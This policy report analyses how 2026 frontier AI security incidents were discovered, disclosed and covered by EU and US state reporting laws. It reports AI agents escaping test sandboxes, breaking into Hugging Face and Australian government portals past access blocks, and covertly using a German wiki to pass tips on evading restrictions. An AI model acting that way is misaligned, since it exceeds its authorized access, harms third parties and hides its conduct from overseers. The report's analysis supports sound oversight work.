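# International cooperation on reporting and responding to security incidents in frontier AI systems

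## What a security incident in a frontier AI system is, and who handles it

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, together with the software, tools and infrastructure that run it. A security incident occurs when someone steals such a system, tampers with it or accesses it without permission, or when the system itself acts on other computer systems without permission. Some of these incidents are ordinary computer crimes against AI companies, but others have little precedent, especially those in which an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little human direction) breaks into a third party's network.

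Companies and governments have long experience of handling computer break-ins, and much of it, though not all, applies to AI incidents. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts and judged that data leaks and privacy breaches already fit established practice. For stolen models, attacks on a model's integrity and misbehaving models, they found no clear way to detect the event, trace its source or repair the damage. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, so they have some interest in finding gaps.

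### Four kinds of incident

Theft of model weights is the simplest kind of incident to describe. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the company seeing what they do with it. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, and took model weights and datasets belonging to some of them, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information*. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks referred to "incomplete models". Neither article identifies a frontier model among the losses. The case is useful mainly as an example of the order in which companies learn of a theft. The company whose servers hold the weights is likely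 to notice first, and the owner of the data may hear days or weeks later. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that Fireworks discovered the break-in on 6 October, Uber learned of it on 9 October, and Notion, another customer, dates its first notice to 2 November.

Tampering means altering a model, its training data or the software around it. On 29 October 2026 an intruder put a malicious copy of Anthropic's coding extension, Claude Code, into the marketplace of the coding company Cursor. It stayed there for about eleven hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor, a hidden way into their machines. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, traces the intrusion to an access key stolen from Fireworks, so a theft from one company helped an intruder plant a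 altered copy of Anthropic's product in Cursor's marketplace. The intruder altered software that connects to a model, not the model itself. Poisoned training data is harder to spot, because a model can behave normally until it receives the input the attacker chose. The first person to notice may well be a user who sees odd behavior months later. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, point out that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, and that this minimum period may end before anyone recognizes a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually.

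In a misuse incident, an attacker uses a model for their own ends without altering it. Criminals have hijacked companies' paid access to AI models and resold it. Greig describes such cases across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, drawing on the work of Google and its incident-response unit Mandiant. The account holder may be the first to notice, because of the bill. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access. If the attacker instead opens an account under a false name, there is no defrauded account holder to notice the charges. The developer is then better placed to notice the misuse than the eventual victim, because it can watch how customers use the model, while the victim sees a break-in and may find no evidence that an AI model was involved.

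The last kind of incident is an agent acting on outside systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The victim of such an intrusion is likely to notice it early, but only the developer can say whose agent it was. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent, the company did not know who was responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. OpenAI states that its security team found the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two teams made contact.

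Whether an agent's unauthorized action counts as a security incident depends on the definition. Pustozerova and colleagues separate safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. By that definition, the July break-in was a safety failure at OpenAI, and they set it and similar events at Anthropic apart from the compromised agents that are their main subject. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of agent failures, uses a broader scheme from the software-security project OWASP and lists agents that behave harmfully outside their authorized scope alongside tampered models and datasets. The broader scheme seems more practical for cooperation between countries, because the victim has lost data or credentials either way and needs the same help. The evidence differs, however. A standard security report is used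 to collect information about an unknown attacker, whereas here the "attacker" is a known company that has logs of what its agent did and a stake in how others describe the incident.

The kinds of incident overlap. In adversarial distillation, for example, a rival trains its own model on answers extracted from someone else's. Just Security describes campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded the developers' defenses. The method was misuse, since the weights never left the developers' servers, but some of the models' abilities still went abroad, much as they would have after a theft. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much ability was transferred.

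### Sharing, reporting and response

Three different activities follow from incidents, and people often use their names interchangeably. The clearest attempt to separate them comes from an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares them on four points:

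| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving authorities awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
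| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Suppose that a developer's staff notice someone probing for model weights through a flaw in a widely used server program. The attempt fails. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and telling rival developers about the flaw that afternoon is information sharing. If the intruder comes back and copies the weights, the law may oblige the developer to send a regulator a formal message within a fixed number of days. That is a report. Shutting down the server, replacing passwords and searching for the copy is incident response, and it ought to begin before anyone has finished writing to the regulator. (A message from one government to another about the theft is a further step again, and the usual word for it is notification.)

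If the law treated the afternoon's message to rivals as proof that a reportable incident had occurred, and the deadline for reporting to the regulator ran from then, the developer's lawyers would hold the message back until they were sure of the facts. Meanwhile, the rivals, who run the same server program, would stay exposed. The Frontier Model Forum's main reason for keeping the channels separate is that companies that expect sharing to trigger a regulatory duty "will rationally limit what they share". The Forum also warns that, if the channels are confused, a deadline that assumes a finished analysis will produce early and unreliable reports, and a government that has made reporting compulsory may believe it can now respond to incidents even though it has nobody to act on the reports.

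The Forum is not neutral, because its members are the companies that reporting duties would bind, and they stand to gain from narrow definitions of what they must report. Its brief also argues from incentives and does not measure how much existing duties have reduced sharing. Still, the incentive is plausible, and Gekker and colleagues recommend measures that address it: legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and strict rules on who may use shared information and for what. They also suggest linking sharing to reporting in some cases. A sharing body might, where appropriate, ask members to report incidents in return for the benefits of membership.

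The argument supports keeping the two channels separate, but not doing without a duty to report. A regulator can require companies to report every theft of weights and still promise not to penalize a company for what it told its peers about a failed attempt. The Frontier Model Forum observes this separation. In slides for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop two days after the brief, it stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

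The remaining disagreement is about near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) recommends telling governments about a few types of event, including stolen weights, before any harm is confirmed. It argues that these events leave little time to intervene, that they could cause severe and irreversible damage, and that no single actor can see both the danger and its results.

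### Why one country often cannot handle an incident alone

A single incident can involve four countries. The developer may have its offices in one and rent servers in another, while its model attacks a victim in a third and a stolen copy of the model runs in a fourth. Each government can then handle only part of the response. The developer's home country can order it to hand over logs or switch the model off. Police in the country where the servers are located can seize them. The victim's country has the traces of the intrusion and the people who need protection. Only the country where the stolen copy runs can lawfully enter the building and stop it, and even that country may not be able to stop every copy if the thief has passed the model on.

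Responders can also become dependent on other countries partway through a response. An American developer's agents caused the July break-in that Hugging Face's staff investigated. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff tried to analyze it with Anthropic's models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the China-based company Z.ai. By the end of the month, the news had also reached authorities in other countries. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that the models had reached more outside services than the company first reported.

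The law also makes investigations harder. The logs that investigators want may contain personal data protected by EU privacy rules, so a company cannot simply send them to any government that asks. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts and list the legal treatment of agents that operate across several jurisdictions as an open question.

Not every incident needs international cooperation. If a thief steals a password from a hosting company and uses it to attack customers in the same country, local police and the companies' engineers may be enough. Cooperation matters when someone abroad has evidence or control that the responders lack, or runs the same software without knowing it is vulnerable.

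### Who does what

The developer has the most power over its own model. Gekker and colleagues write that in an emergency it can cut off customers' access, isolate the servers that answer requests, restrict what an agent may do, return to an earlier version known to be safe, or retrain the model. These measures work only on copies the developer still controls. The hosting company owns or rents out the machines, sees logins and traffic, and can disconnect a customer, though it may not know what the customer's model is doing. The victim can block access to its own systems and preserve evidence, but it often cannot tell who broke in and may need outside help to find out. A company can also have two of these roles at once. Fireworks was host to its customers and itself a victim, and its second breach in October came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' own machines.

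On the public side, a regulator receives reports and can penalize a company that fails to send them. In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Technical help usually comes from a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), such as ThaiCERT, which handles cyber incidents for a country or an organization. CSIRTs collect technical details, warn the organizations they serve and talk to their counterparts abroad. Police get involved when there is a crime to investigate. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the July break-in, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

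The newer AI security institutes, some of which are called AI safety institutes, are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. A CSIRT can say how an intruder got in, but an institute that has tested the model is better able to judge whether the agent could do the same thing elsewhere. Most institutes have no power to give a company orders.

Foreign ministries may matter a great deal, even though they have the least technical knowledge of the organizations involved. If an AI agent from one country enters a government network in another, the victim's government has to decide whether the intrusion was a company's accident or a state's attack. An engineer's email will not settle that, because someone has to speak for the state. To communicate quickly, each government needs a point of contact, a named office that sends and receives urgent messages.

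### Binding on whom?

Arrangements among these actors range from loose to strict. The loosest are informal contacts, such as one security team telephoning another. Declarations, accords and guidelines are stricter but non-binding. They create expectations, and a government or company that ignores them may harm its reputation but breaks no law. National laws and treaties between states are binding, which means that breaching them is unlawful even if no penalty follows. EU legislation has features of both. Member states adopt it together, as they would a treaty, and much of it then applies directly to companies in all of them, as national law does.

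Binding rules also differ in who must report. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, place the duty on companies, while the International Health Regulations place it on states. Gomez and colleagues note that the regulations require notification of even a single case of smallpox. Voluntary arrangements divide in the same way, since governments sign declarations with one another and AI companies, such as the Forum's members, make agreements among themselves.

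A duty on companies to report incidents cannot replace a duty on states to warn each other, nor can the second replace the first. A developer that reports a theft of model weights to its own regulator has met its legal obligation, but its report does not ensure that the regulator's government will warn the country where the stolen copy is running. A treaty could require that warning. However, a government can pass on only what it knows, and if no law requires the developer to report the theft, the government may learn of it from the press.

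## How the cross-border incidents of 2026 were discovered and disclosed

Each of the 2026 incidents has four key dates: when an AI agent entered someone else's system, when its developer found out, when the developer first told the victim or the victim's government, and when the public heard. How quickly the developer finds out depends mainly on how closely it watches its agents. How quickly it then tells the victim or government depends on how it responds to the discovery. The July attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI and Anthropic to search the records of earlier tests, and they found older intrusions they had missed, including one into an Australian government website.

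### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Agents in a test of hacking skill ran code inside Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level control of one server cluster and copied four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents reached only five datasets of customer content, all apparently related to the test.

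Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity on their own servers, but nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

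OpenAI acted within two days of the alert, but there had been earlier signs. On 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June on-call staff traced a monitoring tool's alert to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down, but the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

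Nearly all of this chronology comes from OpenAI. Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, analyzed the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. That period excludes the missed alerts of May and June and the days when OpenAI identified its agents and told Hugging Face.

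### Tests run by outside contractors

Anthropic began its own search after OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs. It halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July after spotting suspicious transcripts, and by the next day it had found three intrusions. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July and disclosed the intrusions publicly on 30 July. The earliest intrusion happened in April, at least 85 days before Anthropic knew about it.

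In the most serious case, a Claude model took credentials from a real company and opened a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. A second model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it about an hour later. A third model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

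All three intrusions began in tests run by a contractor, Irregular. The instructions falsely told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic added monitoring. Perhaps each assumed that the other had checked, though OpenAI missed its warnings in tests that it ran itself.

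Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published. Press accounts do not identify the three, so outsiders cannot tell whether the intrusions crossed a border.

Google's case seems superficially similar, since its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test that an outside lab ran. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The exact dates are less clear, but the news was probably public by 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* mentions the Gemini intrusions in its report on a hearing held that day.

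### The Australian Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and an agency called Services Australia runs a public website with statistics about it. On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model was working through a research task about public spending on medicines. The website blocked its requests several times. In the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the agent found a way around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files. (WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) has the entry on 18 July, which looks like a slip, since the transcript and the other accounts all have June.)

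OpenAI later described what its models had reached at four Australian agencies, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the details:

- At Services Australia, the model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. It did not reach individual patient records.
- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, it obtained configuration details, job logs and website metadata, but no individual's crime records.
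- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been open to them. They did not reach medical records or identifiable survey answers.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public anyway. Their attempts to get past the access controls failed.

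The number of sites is in some doubt. The Australian Computer Society's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports at least five.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time and found it when reviewing old test records after the Hugging Face attack. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the entry. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person, and the intrusion did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then.

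OpenAI sent the warning on 10 September, 30 days after the discovery and 84 days after the agent's entry (83 in Australian time, where the entry was early on 19 June). The warning was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from them. The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning, and staff first saw it about 35 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. After a weekend, they began to check whether the vulnerability was real. On 15 September they confirmed it, rated its impact as low, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the National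 Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email. WBOI reported that, according to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, officials did not feel sure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September.

Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and announced a review. OpenAI apologized four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again before a parliamentary committee on 6 October.

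### The delays compared

Less is known about two other sets of intrusions. Sputnik's *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026) cites a Reuters report from early September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the claim deserves some caution. OpenAI's agents also targeted US government websites, but accounts differ on whether they got in. Stone refers to attempts, while FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that agents infiltrated sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

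The table gives all dates in 2026 and counts delays in days. A dash marks a date that the accounts above do not settle.

| Incident | Entry | Developer finds out | Developer tells victim | Public learns | Entry to discovery | Discovery to warning | Warning to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 | 30 | 14 |
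| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one not yet reached | 30 July | 85 to 114 for the earliest | 3 | 3 |
| Three companies (Google) | – | – | – | By early October | – | – | – |
| German website (OpenAI) | Spring | – | – | Early September | – | – | – |

For the Hugging Face incident, the date under "Public learns" is the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly five days earlier.

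An average calculated from this table would be misleading, because the table includes only cases that a developer went looking for, a victim noticed or a journalist heard about. According to ACS, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents of this sort, and only a few of them appear here. A company that never searched its records would have no row, and would look better than Anthropic as a result. The table probably also makes detection look faster than it is, because an intrusion from April that nobody has found yet would not be counted. There is some reason to think such cases exist. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his company had found similar earlier incidents at other frontier laboratories. All the cases in the table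 come from developers' own training and testing, so they are weak evidence of how quickly anyone would discover a theft of model weights.

### Where the procedures failed

In both cases with an exact entry date, the developer took longer to notice the intrusion than to tell the victim. The difference was even larger for Anthropic's earliest intrusion. Even if OpenAI had emailed Services Australia within an hour of the discovery in August, the warning would have come 54 days after the agent got in. Developers can't count on victims to notice intrusions either. Hugging Face did, but the two organizations that Anthropic reached did not, and Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Searching records afterward is possible but expensive. OpenAI said, either to the committee's inquiry or shortly before it, that it was spending more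 than $500,000 a day to go through about 50 petabytes of records.

The choice of inbox is harder to judge. The address was meant for strangers to report security flaws, and a security team that treated the matter as an ordinary flaw might well have picked it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Gallagher admitted that the inbox attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it once a day. But Stone points out that OpenAI has roughly 75 staff in Australia and has retained a lobbying firm since July, and that released emails show its representatives coordinating announcements with ministers' offices. The company clearly knew how to reach the government, but it seems to have lacked a rule requiring more than a tip-off when its own agent intrudes into a government system.

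OpenAI took a month to send the email, which then sat unread for a day and a half, so a better address would have helped only a little. Services Australia told its technical experts first and did not tell the AI Safety Institute until someone in the minister's office asked about it. Services Australia's security chief said the early effort had gone into verifying and fixing the problem. That was a reasonable priority for one agency, but it meant that the institute, which was set up to understand AI models, played no part in the first nine days.

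OpenAI said it stayed silent for a month because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organizations. Kwon told the committee that the company now thinks "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should have gone through the right channels so that several parts of government knew. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI also accepted in its written apology that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

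Waiting to issue a warning can prevent false alarms, which waste the time of people who may have real attacks to deal with, and can spare a company from having to correct itself in public. In the Medicare case, however, the extra month did not make the warning accurate. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, and Services Australia passed this assurance on to its minister on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved. Owners need to cancel credentials that are in the wrong hands, and an assurance that the credentials are safe makes them less likely to do so.

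The Hugging Face case went better, partly because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face before it understood what had happened. OpenAI's staff had some stolen credentials but did not know how they related to the incident, while Hugging Face had traces of an attacker it could not identify. Neither company could have connected this evidence by investigating longer on its own.

Google publicly disclosed its case when a newspaper asked about it. OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September but left out the Medicare intrusion. Tom's Hardware suggests this was because OpenAI's new reporting framework puts cases that affect third parties on a slower track. The omission also worried people in Canberra, though not because they wanted the breach made public. On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether OpenAI was about to announce it, and the security chief at Services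 Australia later wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. Some of the 14-day delay between the email and the announcement therefore suited both the government and OpenAI.

Delaying public disclosure can be defensible if the victim has been warned privately, because it can already act and may need time to fix the weakness before others learn of it. Other organizations with the same weakness cannot act unless someone tells them separately. The two weeks before Albanese's announcement are therefore easier to defend than the month in which only OpenAI knew. Google's delay cannot yet be compared in this way because it is unclear when the company told the three businesses that its model had entered their systems.

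## Setting the duty to report: definitions, deadlines and recipients

A legal duty to report prevents a company from deciding for itself when to give a warning, but only for events that fit the law's definition. The intrusions of 2026 mostly seem to fall outside the definitions in US state laws, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers them. Drafters must decide which events trigger the duty, who must report them and to which authority, how soon, what the report must contain, and what happens to a company that fails to report.

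### Four laws compared

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must report "serious incidents", which Fischer and Presta summarize as four kinds of harm. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

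In the United States, the states have acted first. In California, the governor signed the Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. In New York, the governor signed the final version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

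| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property | Mostly death, injury or very large damage | As in California | As in California |
| Who reports | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | As in California | As in California |
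| Recipient | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
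| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of annual sales | Civil penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| Status | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records, so the maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois would equal about two days of that spending. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $600 million. The New York and Illinois fines for failing to report also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the acts set no fine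 for ignoring it.

An authority also has to find out when a company fails to report an incident. Illinois protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the authorities about a violation, and all three states let members of the public report incidents. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore report an incident itself. However, the authorities must review reports from developers, but can choose whether to review those from the public.

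### Harm as the trigger

The state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The three definitions are almost word for word the same, and each covers four kinds of event:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
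- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. New York and Illinois specify that a fall in share value does not count as damage.

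OpenAI's agents did both of those things when they attacked Hugging Face. But no injuries were reported, and no account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. That leaves deception, the only one of the four that requires no actual harm. The agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. They got around a control, but it is much less clear that they deceived OpenAI, and none of the three laws defines "deceptive techniques".

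The takeover of a German website may be a stronger candidate for mandatory reporting. Between 11 May and 2 July, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a site that programmers edit together, as a message board. The traces they left included tips on getting around restrictions and hiding certain behavior, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. A regulator could call that deception of the developer, but would still have to show that it materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI also disputes some of the researchers' interpretations. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' reporting threshold.

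The treatment of stolen weights is harder to defend. If a thief copied the complete weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report it to these states until someone was killed or injured, or another part of the definition applied. By then the copy could have been abroad for months. Gomez and colleagues recommend telling governments about such a theft before anyone confirms harm, which seems clearly right for an international warning system.

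The 24-hour deadline applies only when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Unless the model has deceived its developer, an event generally qualifies as a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt or enormous damage has occurred. The deadline would therefore not normally apply to an agent that enters a hospital's network and is about to interfere with its equipment.

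Companies can apply a harm threshold without much argument, and authorities get few trivial reports. But it fits poorly with the California Legislature's stated purpose of keeping authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", because companies don't have to report a risk until it has caused harm, such as a death.

An earlier text of the New York State Senate's bill set a lower threshold, defining a "safety incident" as one of several listed kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The Hugging Face attack would have had a better chance of meeting that test, because the test did not require anyone to be hurt. The final version brought some key definitions closer to California's. New York thus kept a much shorter deadline than California but applied it to the same narrow set of events.

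### The European Commission's inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic at a summit in Dublin, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But a Commission spokesperson later said that the Commission had "only" sent requests for information and was assessing the two companies' answers. Newsit reports the spokesperson's statement and adds that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December 2026 or possibly January.

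Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office uses requests for information to investigate before it opens formal proceedings. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. It sent its first requests to AI companies on 29 August, less than a month after its powers began, and wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins in October. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission has not found a breach of the Act.

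OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to the Commission, partly because the attack did not obviously cause any of the four kinds of harm in the definition. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding.

The other reason is that OpenAI was testing its models when the attack happened. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. The argument makes practical sense, because a break-in by an unreleased agent harms the victim just as much. But it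 would be risky to build a reporting system on this argument before a court has accepted it, and the companies have reason to contest it.

The Commission's position on DseWiki is similarly uncertain. On 7 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that it had received OpenAI's incident report, as The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* also reports. Outside researchers had published their findings about the site three days earlier. Regnier would not say when OpenAI's report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the takeover before or after the researchers exposed it, or whether it acted "without undue delay". That standard is hard to check even when the dates are public.

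### When the clock starts

A deadline in hours or days is easier to enforce, but much depends on when it starts. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York's law starts the clock at a reasonable belief or a "determination", so a company could try to argue for the later one. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the duty as running from the determination, and reports that the 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in the negotiations.

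If the reporting deadline starts only when a company determines that an incident has occurred, the company has an incentive to investigate slowly. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have justified not telling Services Australia for a month by saying that it had not yet made a determination. The Illinois wording makes this excuse harder to use, though lawyers can still argue about how many facts make a belief reasonable.

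If these laws had covered the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI had known enough to trigger the reporting duty when it found the records on 11 August, its report would have been due by 26 August in California and 14 August in Illinois. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, 15 days after the California deadline and 27 days after the Illinois one.

When a contractor runs the tests, the reporting period may start even later. The state laws place the duty to report on the developer, and the deadline depends on what the developer knows. If a testing company such as Irregular saw a Claude model break into a real business, the company would have no duty under these laws to tell the state, and Anthropic's reporting period would probably not start until Anthropic heard about it. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to make their contractors tell them about such discoveries immediately.

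### What a report contains and who can read it

The state laws require very little content. For the Hugging Face attack, a developer could fill in the four fields of the reporting form like this:

- Date: 11–13 July 2026.
- Reasons the event qualifies: none that is clear, because the attack caused no known injury or catastrophic damage.
- Short and plain statement: during a test of hacking skill, AI agents reached the internet through an unknown flaw, ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.
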